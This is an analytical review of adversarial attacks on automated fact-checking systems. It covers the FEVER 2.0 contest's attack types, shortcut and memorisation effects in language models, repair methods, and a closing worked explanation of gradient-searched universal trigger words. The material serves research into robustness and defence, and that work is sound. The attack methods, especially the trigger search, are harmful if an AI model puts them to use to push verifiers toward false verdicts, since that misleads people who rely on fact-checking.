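Shortcuts of this kind persist. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested claim-only models on four datasets. AVeriTeC contains real claims from fact-checking organisations, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER are about climate change. The simplest model is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word in the claim.

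The table gives macro-F1, which counts every label equally. Plain accuracy would be misleading because almost 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, so a model could score fairly well by always predicting "refuted".

| Dataset | Random guessing | Claim-only logistic regression | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 70.0 |
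| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 32.0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

Verdicts are hardest to guess from the wording in SciFact and easiest in ClimateCheck, where the word-counting model beat every system that used retrieved evidence. But only the word-counting model had trained on ClimateCheck. The other systems' searches also often returned irrelevant abstracts, because social media posts share few words with scientific papers. The word-counting model's 59.5 is good evidence of a shortcut in the dataset, but the 32.0 with retrieved evidence mostly reflects poor retrieval and unfamiliar material.

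Large language models can also do well without evidence. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 81.0% correctly from the claims alone and 87.3% with gold evidence, a difference of four claims. The older GPT-4o did much worse in *ClaimCheck* (2025), scoring 53.2% on AVeriTeC's development set without evidence. InFact, which uses the same model with evidence, scored 72.4%.

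Neither model had the usual training on AVeriTeC's labels, so memory is a more likely explanation than giveaway phrases. The claims come from published fact-checks, which a language model may have seen in pretraining. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *VERITAS* by having models judge claims from before and after their knowledge cutoffs without web search. On a verdict scale from -1 to 1, the mean squared error rose from roughly 0.6 before the cutoff to above 0.8 after it.

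But memory can't be the whole explanation. On claims from early 2026, after the cutoff of every model tested, Gemini 3 Flash was right 81.4% of the time without searching and 90.5% with search. Half of these claims were acceptable and half were not, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Many of the claims came with images or videos, which may have helped, and some false claims are implausible.

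Models might also guess verdicts from wording, because the benchmark's creators had language models produce the acceptable half of the claims by correcting false ones. Rothermel and colleagues found no noticeable advantage on the corrected claims but warn that their style could still expose shortcuts. That worry is reasonable given the results from another benchmark, HaluEval QA, where hallucinated answers are much longer than accurate ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that six surface features separate the two kinds of answer with a score of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

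Removing the evidence tests more directly whether a verdict depends on it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information", but the models often kept their verdicts. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, Llama 3 gave the same verdict after its supporting sentence was deleted, and cited an irrelevant sentence instead.

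Some of this persistence may be legitimate, because FEVER's evidence lists are incomplete and a second good sentence may remain after the first deletion. That explanation weakens with each round of deletion. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the effect to memorised knowledge. A symmetric test would also expose a model that answers from memory, because such a model gives a claim the same verdict whatever the evidence. But the test couldn't distinguish that model from one that relies on phrases like "did not" in the claim.

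## The FEVER 2.0 contest of building, breaking and fixing verifiers

The first attacks on FEVER systems came largely from the people who had created the dataset. In 2019 they opened the work to others with FEVER 2.0, a contest in which teams could build verifiers, attack one another's verifiers and then fix them.

The contest's format comes from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which small teams write software to a specification that includes security goals, other teams look for defects in it, and the builders then fix what they can. If a fix shows that several bug reports had the same cause, the builders regain points and the attackers lose some, so attackers gain little by reporting one weakness many times. Allyson Ettinger and colleagues borrowed the idea for a language-processing contest in 2017. FEVER 2.0 later kept the three phases but had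 no penalty for duplicates, so an attacker could make dozens of claims from one template and have each one count.

### Rules and entrants

Builders trained their systems on the original FEVER data and submitted them with a common interface so the organisers could host them all. The eight systems were UNC, UCL, Athene and Papelo from the 2018 contest, the organisers' 2018 baseline, and the newcomers DOMLIN, CUNLP and GPLSI.

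During the breaking phase, attackers could test 50 claims twice a day in an online sandbox. Kim and Allan's *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* reports one trial of five claims on seven of the systems. The systems gave the right label in 14 of 35 cases, but the evidence was also right in only one of them, when UNC's system confirmed that Borneo is larger than Crete.

A final submission could contain up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable ones. Attackers had to supply evidence for the supported and refuted claims. The organisers checked whether every claim was valid, released half to the fixers and kept the other half as a blind test.

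The checks caught a faulty assumption as well as typing errors. Kim and Allan had assumed that if Wikipedia calls something "not clear", a claim about it must be undecidable. The annotators disagreed and rejected 17 of the 20 such claims for which the team published judgements.

Only three new builders, three breakers and one fixer qualified, while a further 59 teams had entered the ongoing original FEVER task, according to the workshop's proceedings, *Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019).

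### Good scores that did not survive the attacks

The organisers' report by Thorne and colleagues gives each system's FEVER score on ordinary test claims and its resilience to the attackers' claims.

| System | FEVER score (%) | Resilience (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 | 20.05 |
| UCL | 62.52 | 35.83 | 26.69 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 | 32.64 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 | 34.16 |
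| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 | 33.74 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 | 36.23 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 | 38.44 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 | 16.39 |

The eight systems averaged 58% on ordinary claims and 29% on adversarial ones. DOMLIN, which used BERT both to select sentences and to reach a verdict, scored best on ordinary claims, almost six points above UCL's 2018 system, but the two were level on adversarial claims. GPLSI kept Athene's page search and verdict model and changed only the sentence selection. It did worse than Athene on ordinary claims and worse still on adversarial ones.

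Papelo came first in resilience, although six systems beat it on ordinary claims. Its tendency to answer "not enough info" to unfamiliar claims raises the resilience score, so the ranking does not show that it reasoned better. About a third of the attackers' claims were undecidable, so a program that always gave this answer would have had a resilience of about 33%, level with or ahead of five of the eight systems. In Kim and Allan's trial, where every claim was decidable, Papelo got all five labels wrong, as expected given this tendency. It also considered only single pieces of evidence, so skill with complex claims is unlikely to explain its rank.

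### How the attackers ranked

The next table covers the blind half of the claims, with potency before and after the correction for validity.

| Attacker | Claims | Valid (%) | Raw potency (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.81 | 78.80 | 66.83 |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.44 | 68.51 | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.71 | 79.66 | 51.54 |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.33 | 60.34 | 49.68 |

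For comparison, the same systems failed on about 42% of ordinary test claims.

The winner, TMLab, submitted only 155 claims. Niewiński and colleagues explain that a language model generated 104 of them and the team wrote the other 51 by hand. The generated claims were hard for people too, since two linguists who independently labelled them agreed on only 58.5%.

CUNLP, a team led from Columbia University, objected to being compared with much smaller entries. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) point out in *DeSePtion* that their 200 or so most effective claims had a higher potency than either rival's whole submission. However, they picked those claims after seeing the results, and the other teams could have trimmed their entries in the same way.

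Submission size matters more for resilience, because the formula does not account for how many claims each attacker submitted. One TMLab claim therefore counted about 6.6 times as much as one from CUNLP. Thorne and Vlachos had planned to pool all the accepted claims, in which case CUNLP and the organisers' rules would have supplied about 86% of the test.

The potency figures also seem to include failures on invalid claims. The systems averaged 13.75 correct answers on 18 of NbAuzDrLqg's valid claims, which is already more than 20.34% of the team's 66 valid claims, so its raw potency must refer to all 102 of its claims. The published counts allow a rough correction, which leaves the teams in the same order. Averaged over systems, the share of submitted claims that were valid and fooled a system is about 64% for TMLab, 54–58% for CUNLP and 44–51% for NbAuzDrLqg.

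Papelo's team also entered an attack. Its potency of 64.79% would have put it second, and 91% of its claims were valid. The organisers disqualified it and left it out of the resilience scores because all its claims were undecidable and the rules required a balance of the three labels. The rule is sensible because an attack made only of undecidable claims doesn't test whether a system can find evidence, and a program that always answered "not enough info" would defeat it completely. Counting the attack would probably also have favoured Papelo's own verifier, given that verifier's tendencies.

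### Reading the results by type of attack

Thorne and colleagues also broke the results down by type of attack, counting only valid claims and leaving out types with five or fewer. The percentages are averages over the eight systems.

| Attacker | Type of claim | Claims | Right label (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNLP | Several facts (multi-hop) | 130 | 51.64 | 31.54 |
| CUNLP | Several facts and times | 24 | 24.48 | 8.33 |
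| CUNLP | Altered dates | 94 | 34.18 | 27.53 |
| CUNLP | Replaced words | 71 | 29.08 | 28.87 |
| CUNLP | Joined claims | 50 | 42.50 | 38.25 |
| CUNLP | Added phrases | 20 | 55.63 | 55.63 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | Undecidable filler | 18 | 76.39 | 76.39 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | Area comparisons (SubsetNum) | 38 | 16.12 | 0.00 |
| TMLab | Generated | 44 | 40.63 | 38.07 |
| TMLab | Paraphrases | 9 | 43.06 | 0.00 |

The two zeros have different causes. On TMLab's paraphrases, the systems often chose the right label but never found the evidence to go with it. Even the correct labels may mean little. TMLab wrote claims by hand mainly because its language model had produced so few supported ones, and if the paraphrases were mostly supported, a system that tended to answer "supported" could be right by default.

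On SubsetNum, the systems usually got the label wrong too, with 49 of 304 correct. Every claim was either supported or refuted, so guessing at random between those two labels would be right about half the time. Kim and Allan had expected the systems to answer "not enough info", which would explain why they did so much worse than chance.

A score of zero also depends on which evidence the attackers listed. Kim and Allan acknowledge that several of their trial claims had many possible sources, so a system could have found good but unlisted evidence and still scored zero.

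The difference between the last two columns gives some idea of where systems failed. On multi-hop claims, almost two fifths of the correct labels lacked complete evidence. On claims with replaced words, nearly every correct label had complete evidence, but fewer than a third of the labels were correct, so systems probably had more trouble choosing the verdict than finding the evidence.

Some rows hardly show an attack. NbAuzDrLqg added the undecidable filler only to balance its submission and did not design it to be difficult. The score on claims with CUNLP's added phrases was less than three points below the average for ordinary claims. Several rows also rest on very few claims. With nine paraphrases, one claim changes a system's label accuracy by 11 points.

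Still, TMLab's handwritten claims, including the paraphrases, seem to have contributed a great deal to its victory. A FEVER score of 38.07% on 44 generated claims amounts to an average of 16.75 correct answers per system. TMLab's raw potency implies the same average across all 79 of its claims, so the systems apparently scored nothing on the other 35, which included all the handwritten ones.

A later survey by Liu and colleagues misreports these results. It assigns the zero FEVER score to TMLab's generated claims instead of its paraphrases, and credits the SubsetNum result to CUNLP's members, although the attack was Kim and Allan's. It also describes both zeros as failures to find evidence "despite correct labeling", which is wrong for SubsetNum.

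### The released claims

The half the organisers released contains 1,174 claims and has become a standard test set. Pavlíček and colleagues still used FEVER 2.0 for part of their 2026 study. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* attributes the claims to the contest's participants, but the organisers generated many of them with their own rules, which produced 42% of the blind half.

The released half probably also contains invalid claims, although Kim and Allan write that the fixers received only accepted ones. The two halves total 2,354 claims, almost exactly the number that the three qualifying teams and the organisers had submitted, so few, if any, could have been removed. About 19% of the blind half was invalid. If the released half is similar, even a perfect verifier would appear to make mistakes on it.

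### One repair

CUNLP, the only team to enter the fixing phase, changed its verifier in three ways. A new component reranked the candidate Wikipedia pages, using their titles and choosing one page at a time. A second component selected evidence sentences in sequence and gave a provisional verdict after each, which it could revise as evidence accumulated. Finally, hand-written rules handled dates. For a claim that something was true three years after 2009, the rules calculated 2012 and compared it with the date in the evidence.

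The team trained the repaired system only on the original FEVER training claims. The entry therefore tests a redesign inspired by the attacks, not adversarial training, in which a model is trained on the attacks.

The repaired system's FEVER score on ordinary claims rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%, and its resilience rose by 3.69 points to 36.61%, just behind Papelo. It still failed on more than 63% of the weighted adversarial test. Kim and Allan misread these results as a jump from 32.92% to 68.80%, and speculated that the system had been easy to repair because the attacks were too similar. They were comparing the old system's resilience with the new system's score on ordinary claims.

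The gain was larger on the released claims, at 7.16 points of FEVER score. Removing the date rules reduced it by 1.45 points, and removing the page reranking as well reduced it by another 2.05. The gain may have been larger partly because the team could study the released claims while it worked, and partly because its own claims made up a bigger share of that test than of the resilience score.

Hidey and colleagues also compared the old and new systems on the released claims that they had written themselves:

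| Type of claim | Right label, old (%) | Right label, new (%) | FEVER score, old (%) | FEVER score, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined claims | 16.95 | 40.68 | 16.95 | 40.68 |
| Several facts (multi-hop) | 55.81 | 33.72 | 19.77 | 17.44 |
| Added unverifiable phrases | 48.00 | 80.00 | 48.00 | 80.00 |
| Altered dates | 30.99 | 53.52 | 27.46 | 42.25 |
| Several facts and times | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
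| Ambiguous names | 70.83 | 79.17 | 58.33 | 70.83 |
| Replaced words | 33.33 | 29.76 | 25.00 | 26.19 |

Multi-hop claims were a main target of the repair, and the share of gold evidence that the system found rose from 29% to 45%. But its label accuracy fell by 22 points, and its FEVER score fell slightly. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence.

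A bias toward answering "not enough info" could explain much of the table. If the new system gave that answer more often, it would do better on claims with added unverifiable phrases, which are all undecidable, and on joined claims, which are mostly undecidable. It would do worse on multi-hop claims, about two thirds of which are decidable. The team instead credits the step-by-step verdicts for the gains. Without results for each label, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The improvement on altered dates is more convincing as a repair, because the date rules address a specific weakness and removing them lowered the score.

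One entry is not enough to show how repairable these verifiers were. The team that wrote the fix had also written attacks, and nobody published how the score changed on each rival's claims, so the gain may not extend far beyond weaknesses the team already knew about. The contest also had no second breaking phase in which attackers could have looked for new weaknesses in the repaired system.

A later experiment with the contest's claims suggests that verifiers can be fixed without starting from particular attacks. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced a dataset that pairs each claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit that changes the verdict. The experiment gave verifiers the gold evidence for the contest's supported and refuted claims, so search errors couldn't affect the scores. A large version of ALBERT, a pretrained language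 model, trained on FEVER alone scored 96.47% on ordinary FEVER claims but 72.58% on the contest's claims. Adding the paired data raised its contest score to 80.94% and lowered its score on ordinary claims by less than half a point. Adding MNLI, a general inference dataset, instead lowered the contest score to 69.97%, so the improvement didn't come just from more data.

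## Claims that need several facts, dates or comparisons

Many of the most effective adversarial claims in FEVER 2.0 used ordinary English. They were hard to verify because no single sentence in Wikipedia is enough to support or refute them, so a verifier has to find and combine several facts.

FEVER gave systems little training on claims that need several facts, dates or comparisons. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues point out in *HoVer* (2020) that more than 87% of the dataset's claims need only one Wikipedia article. Fewer than 18% of the development claims contain a date. A system could score well overall but be very bad at combining evidence. Hidey and colleagues report that a system two of them had built in 2018 found the full evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed more.

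### Joined claims, linked pages and rewritten dates

Hidey's team made its attacks mostly by modifying claims from the FEVER development set. To make a joined claim, a program connects two claims about the same subject with a word such as "and". The result is labeled "supported" only if both halves are supported, "refuted" if either half is refuted, and "not enough info" otherwise. For example, the claim that Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author is labeled "not enough info" because her Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but doesn't mention New York.

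Both halves of a joined claim usually concern the same page, which makes the evidence easy to find. On the joined claims in the released half of the contest data, the team's original system found the gold evidence 92% of the time but chose the right label only 17% of the time. It probably took evidence for one half as support for the whole claim, which always gave the wrong label because the team's joined claims were all refuted or undecidable.

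The same system labelled 74.6% of ordinary development claims correctly. If it had judged each half of a joined claim separately at that rate, with independent errors, it would have got both halves right about 56% of the time. So its errors on the joined claims came mostly from failing to combine judgements that it could often make one at a time.

For a multi-hop claim, the team adds a phrase about a person or thing with its own Wikipedia page. A claim that Rob Letterman directed *Goosebumps* becomes a claim that the film's director also co-wrote *Shark Tale*. The film's page confirms who directed it, and Letterman's page confirms that he co-wrote *Shark Tale*. The original system's search fails much more often on these claims, finding the gold evidence only 29% of the time. For a claim attributing the record *Honeymoon* to Elizabeth Woolridge Grant, the legal name of the singer Lana Del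 Rey, it retrieved the page on honeymoons instead of the pages on the singer and the album. The contest's systems failed on 88% of the supported multi-hop claims and 93% of the refuted ones, but on only 50% of the undecidable ones, for which they needed no evidence.

The date attack uses rules to rewrite phrases such as "in 2001". The new phrase can require arithmetic ("4 years before 2005"), give a range ("before 2008") or describe the date in words ("in the first decade of the 21st century"). The evidence stays the same, and the original system still found it for 80% of these claims. It labelled only 31% of the claims correctly, so most of its errors came from inference rather than retrieval.

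A few claims combine both difficulties. To check whether the first governor of the Indiana Territory lived to see it become a state, a system must identify him as William Henry Harrison, find that Indiana became a state in 1816 and that he died in 1841, and then compare the years. The original system found the evidence for about 10% of such claims and labelled about 3% correctly.

### Comparisons and claims generated from two pages

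Kim and Allan built their SubsetNum claims from a simple rule about size. If region $A$ lies inside region $B$, and $B$ is smaller than region $C$, then $A$ is smaller than $C$:

$$A \subset B \ \text{ and } \ \text{area}(B) < \text{area}(C) \ \Rightarrow \ \text{area}(A) < \text{area}(C)$$

A program extracted regions, their areas and the relations between them from Wikipedia, then used them to fill a claim template. One resulting claim was that Nerva, a Spanish town, covers a larger area than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. The listed evidence shows that this is false, because Nerva is in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 km², while Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252 km². During development, the researchers also tried the rule on population, comparing Indonesia with an Iraqi town by using Iraq as the link.

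The claim names Nerva and Madhya Pradesh but not Huelva. A search that uses only the claim's words is likely to miss Huelva's page, and without Huelva's area the verdict model can't complete the comparison. This is probably why the systems scored zero on these claims. If so, the contest barely tested whether they could make the inference. The listed evidence was also narrower than necessary, since Andalusia would work as well as Huelva.

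In this template, the place inside the other region is always the smaller one, so a verifier could get every label right by knowing that towns are smaller than states. A correct label therefore doesn't show that a system followed the chain through Huelva. But the systems' very low label accuracy shows that they didn't use that general knowledge either.

Niewiński and colleagues used a language model to do most of the writing. Their Generative Enhanced Model (GEM) is a modified version of GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues a given text, and GEM also takes a set of words that the continuation should include. In training, the team gave GEM the sentences that came before a chosen sentence in a Wikipedia article, plus 20% to 60% of the chosen sentence's words and sometimes a few irrelevant ones. GEM had to reproduce the sentence and the text after it. It predicted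 53% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, compared with 43% for a GPT-2 trained on the same articles without the extra words.

For each claim, the team picked an article and a second article linked near the start of the first. They gave GEM sentences from both, some words from the second article and finally the title of the first, which GEM used as the start of the claim. One pair covered Remmina, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol. GEM generated the claim that Remmina is a client for Windows that must run on a Linux system. Remmina's page describes it as software for POSIX-based systems, which include Linux.

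GEM seems to have mixed the vocabulary of the two pages more than their facts. A reader could arguably reject the part about Windows from Remmina's page alone, so a claim written from two pages doesn't necessarily take both to check. The team's linguists also found that only 4.3% of GEM's claims were supported, while 72.6% were refuted and another 9.4% contained language errors.

It is harder to say which stage failed on GEM's claims. When the contest's systems chose the right label, they nearly always had complete evidence or needed none. That suggests they had trouble choosing the verdict, but the contest results don't show how often they found good evidence for the claims they mislabelled. Thorne and colleagues attribute the difficulty to combining information from several pages, which may be true of only some claims.

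### Repairing the search and the verdict

The fix that Hidey's team entered in the contest uses pointer networks to choose pages and sentences, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. For a claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya, choosing her page can make the model more likely to choose Barack Obama's page next, even though the claim doesn't name him.

The network that selects sentences also predicts a label at each of its five steps. A sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii doesn't refute the claim until another sentence identifies him as Michelle Obama's husband. If the network picks them in that order, the correct sequence of labels is "not enough info" followed by "refuted" four times. Training rewards the right sentence and the right label together by minimising

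$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\Big[\lambda \log P(p_t \mid p_0,\ldots,p_{t-1}) + \log P(l_t)\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the correct sentence at step $t$, $l_t$ is the correct label given the evidence so far, $k$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sentence selection. The team gave both parts equal weight.

A program extracts simple statements from the claim and the evidence, and three date rules are then applied to them. The first checks whether the evidence date falls within a range, the second adds or subtracts years before comparing, and the third compares the two dates directly.

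The next table lists evidence recall on the team's own claims alongside the change in label accuracy, which helps show whether a gain came from better evidence retrieval or better label prediction.

| Type of claim | Recall, old (%) | Recall, new (%) | Right label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined claims | 92.00 | 92.00 | +23.73 |
| Several facts (multi-hop) | 29.07 | 45.35 | −22.09 |
| Altered dates | 79.59 | 79.59 | +22.53 |
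| Several facts and times | 10.34 | 13.79 | 0.00 |

On claims that join several statements and claims with altered dates, the system found no more evidence than before, so its gains came from more accurate verdicts. On multi-hop claims, which require combining several pieces of evidence, the system got better at finding evidence, but its verdicts became less accurate.

This may happen because the system averages the label probabilities over several steps to reach its final answer. For a multi-hop claim, it should predict "not enough info" until it has the last necessary sentence, so the early steps can pull the average towards that label even when the later steps are right.

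Even with better search, a system can also fail to draw the necessary inference from the pages it finds. The new system had to check the claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. It found the right pages, on Bobby Orr and the tournament, but failed to compare his birth year, 1948, with the tournament's first year, 1976.

In *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, Aly and Vlachos (2022) focused on retrieving evidence. Their system, AdMIRaL, retrieves pages, ranks their sentences and then tries to rewrite the claim piece by piece into the evidence. It marks each piece as equivalent to something in the evidence, contradicted by it or unrelated to it. If any piece is unrelated, AdMIRaL treats the evidence as incomplete and uses the claim and the best sentences so far to generate the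 title of another page.

One claim is that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The false word "Iraqi" would lead an ordinary search towards the wrong people. A system can instead get the host's name, Seth Meyers, from the page on the awards, then find his page and learn that he is American.

For FEVER claims that need two pages, AdMIRaL raised recall among the top five pages from 36% to 71%. On the claims from Hidey's team, recall rose from 54% to 74%. Most of the FEVER gain seems to come from making a second search, since a simpler system that follows Wikipedia's links reached 67%. The check for missing evidence added about two points over always searching again. These figures measure only whether the system found the pages. Aly and Vlachos acknowledge that natural logic, the method behind the check, doesn't suit time ranges or numbers, so AdMIRaL addresses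 the failures on linked pages but not those on dates or comparisons of size.

### An attack or a test of a missing skill

One could object that these claims are not really attacks. Rewording a claim tests whether a verifier still reaches a verdict it could already reach, whereas requiring evidence from a second page creates a new and harder problem. Thorne and colleagues themselves list the lack of complex claims as a shortcoming of the original dataset. On this view, the results show that a model does badly on kinds of claims that were rare in its training data, and they are little evidence that it relies on surface cues.

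AdMIRaL's results give the objection some support. Its initial search, before any second hop, scored 54% on the claims from Hidey's team that need evidence from two pages, and 36% on FEVER's own claims of that kind. At least for that search method, the adversarial claims were no more deceptive than ordinary two-page claims, and the contest just contained more two-page claims.

Hidey's team argues that the attacks are realistic because professional fact-checkers often have to combine sources. It also makes no difference to someone trying to get a falsehood past a verifier whether the verifier fails because it relies on a shortcut or because it had too little training on such claims. An attacker needs no technical skill to attach an unsupported statement to a true one.

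Both views seem right, but about different kinds of claims. Joined claims are closest to attacks, in the sense of misleading rewrites, because the system usually had the evidence and could often judge individual facts. SubsetNum and the linked pages are better described as tests of search and reasoning. Date rewrites fall in between, since the fact stays the same but checking it requires simple arithmetic.

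A fair test needs correct labels, which are harder to assign when claims involve more facts. Kim and Allan's published examples include a claim that Ireland has executed nobody since 1960. Their evidence says that the last execution was in 1954, which supports the claim, yet they list it as refuted. Jiang and colleagues had similar trouble when they built HoVer, a dataset of 26,000 claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. In a check of 100 claims, an additional annotator agreed with the majority only 63% of the time. For example, a claim might say that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, while the evidence describes a 2010 film he made with an English director. The evidence doesn't refute the claim, because he could have made another film that year. Merging "refuted" and "not enough info" raised agreement to 90%, and HoVer uses the merged label.

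HoVer tests models on claims that need evidence from several pages, and provides training data for this task. Its writers lengthened claims by replacing a name with a description from another page, so that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier became the rookie of the year in the 1997 CART season. A keyword search that returned 100 pages found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-page claims, 39% of three-page claims and 15% of four-page claims. A BERT model trained on HoVer labelled 81.2% of claims correctly with complete evidence, 73.7% with retrieved evidence and 63.7% with no evidence. Training therefore helped, though the model again learned partly from the wording of the claims.

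### Language models and splitting claims into parts

Claims that need several facts are still difficult for large language models. In *ReflectFact*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave several systems the gold evidence for the claims in HoVer's development set, so search errors could not affect the results. The table shows macro-F1 by the number of pages needed to check a claim. The last four systems use GPT-4o-mini and break the work into steps.

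| System | Two pages | Three pages | Four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompted directly | 76.09 | 74.48 | 59.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 |
| HiSS | 75.45 | 65.10 | 66.02 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 75.33 | 67.84 | 67.31 |
| BiDeV | 80.08 | 74.57 | 69.95 |
| ReflectFact | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 8 points lower, and Qwen3 16 points lower, when claims needed evidence from four pages instead of two. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest verifiers can do. The results also don't show how well models check claims that join separate facts, such as one in HoVer saying that two named dogs are both breeds, because they group these with claims that require a chain of facts.

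Splitting a claim into parts and checking each one seems especially suited to joined claims, but it can raise or lower a model's score. On claims that need evidence from three pages, HiSS, which uses this method, scored 8 points below the same model with a plain prompt. On *EX-FEVER* (2023), a dataset of 60,000 claims that need two or three steps, it scored 4 points above the plain prompt overall.

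Zhao and colleagues give an example of how checking a claim in steps can cause an error. The claim refers to a 2017 black comedy crime film, and an early step replaces that description with the title *War Dogs*. The film did not come out in 2017, but the replacement removes the false year, so no later step can catch it. ReflectFact has the model recheck each step with the whole task in view. Without those checks, its score on four-page claims fell to 69.98, almost the same as BiDeV's.

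Verifiers can also fail when evidence is incomplete. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) tests them on HoVer claims from which one necessary piece of evidence is missing. A verifier trained to recognise "not enough info" from placeholder evidence never gave that label, and labelled 43% of the claims supported. A verifier trained on examples with a missing piece labelled 76% "not enough info" and only 10% supported. No human validated these test cases, and the remaining evidence may have been enough in some of them. Still, the error resembles the one on joined claims, where verifiers treat partial evidence as complete.

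Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, examined when splitting claims helps. They divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked its evidence. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters then judged the true and false rumours. Its macro-F1 was 0.564 on whole claims and rose to 0.627 when it also received the parts, each with its own evidence and correct label. Repeating all the evidence after every part, still with correct labels, gave 0.587, which was not a statistically significant gain over whole claims.

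Akhter and colleagues conclude that each part of a claim needs its own evidence and a reliable label. The labels seem to matter at least as much as the evidence. With separate evidence but no labels, the score was 0.549, below the result for whole claims. The clear gain came when the model was given labels for whether each part was true, which a working verifier would have to determine itself. On MMM-Fact, a dataset covering many subjects, adding the parts without labels or separate evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

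*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports higher accuracy from a model trained to split claims, but its evaluation includes no multi-hop benchmarks. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) warns that errors from untrained splitting accumulate most on multi-hop claims.

Even when a claim is split perfectly, a system needs a sensible rule for combining the scores of its parts. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that splits a numerical claim into at most two parts and averages their scores with the score of the whole claim. If the whole claim scores 0.8, a true half 0.9 and a false half 0.1, the average is 0.6, which still leans towards "supported". Taking the lowest score would be closer to the rule that a joined claim is false if either half is false.

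## Trigger words found by gradient search

The attacks described so far depend on people working out which wordings or kinds of claim will fool a verifier. An attacker who can see the verifier's weights can calculate this instead. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to find universal triggers, which are short word sequences that push a model towards one label when added to many different inputs. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) tried the method on FEVER claims. Many of the strongest triggers changed the claim's correct label as well as the verifier's answer.

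### How the search picks a word

Suppose an attacker wants a verifier to label supported claims "refuted". The search looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises the model's average loss for the target label $\tilde{y}$:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y}, f(t;x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f(t;x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ with the trigger $t$ in front, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the target label a high probability. Because the average covers many inputs, the trigger should also work on inputs the attacker hasn't tried.

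Testing every word in the vocabulary on every claim would take far too long. But a model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of those numbers changes. If $e$ is the embedding of the current trigger word and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, the loss after the swap is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

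The term $\mathcal{L}(e)$ is the same for every candidate, so the most promising replacement is the word that makes the last term most negative. Once the attacker has the gradient, they can rank the whole vocabulary with little computation.

In a toy case, embeddings have two numbers and the current word is at $(1, 1)$. The loss gradient is $(-1.0, -0.6)$ for one claim and $(0.8, -1.0)$ for another, so the average is $(-0.1, -0.8)$. Replacing the current word with word A, at $(1, 2)$, changes the embedding by $(0, 1)$. The estimated change in average loss is $0 \times (-0.1) + 1 \times (-0.8) = -0.8$.

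| Candidate | Embedding | Change in loss, claim 1 | Change in loss, claim 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | (1, 2) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Word B | (3, 1) | −2.0 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Word C | (0, 2) | +0.4 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

Word B works best on the first claim alone and word C on the second, but word A works best across both.

The formula is a linear approximation of the loss, and it may be inaccurate when two words' embeddings are far apart. Wallace and colleagues therefore run the model with each of the top candidates and keep the ones with the lowest actual loss. They start from a neutral word such as "the", work through the positions in the trigger, and repeat this over batches of examples.

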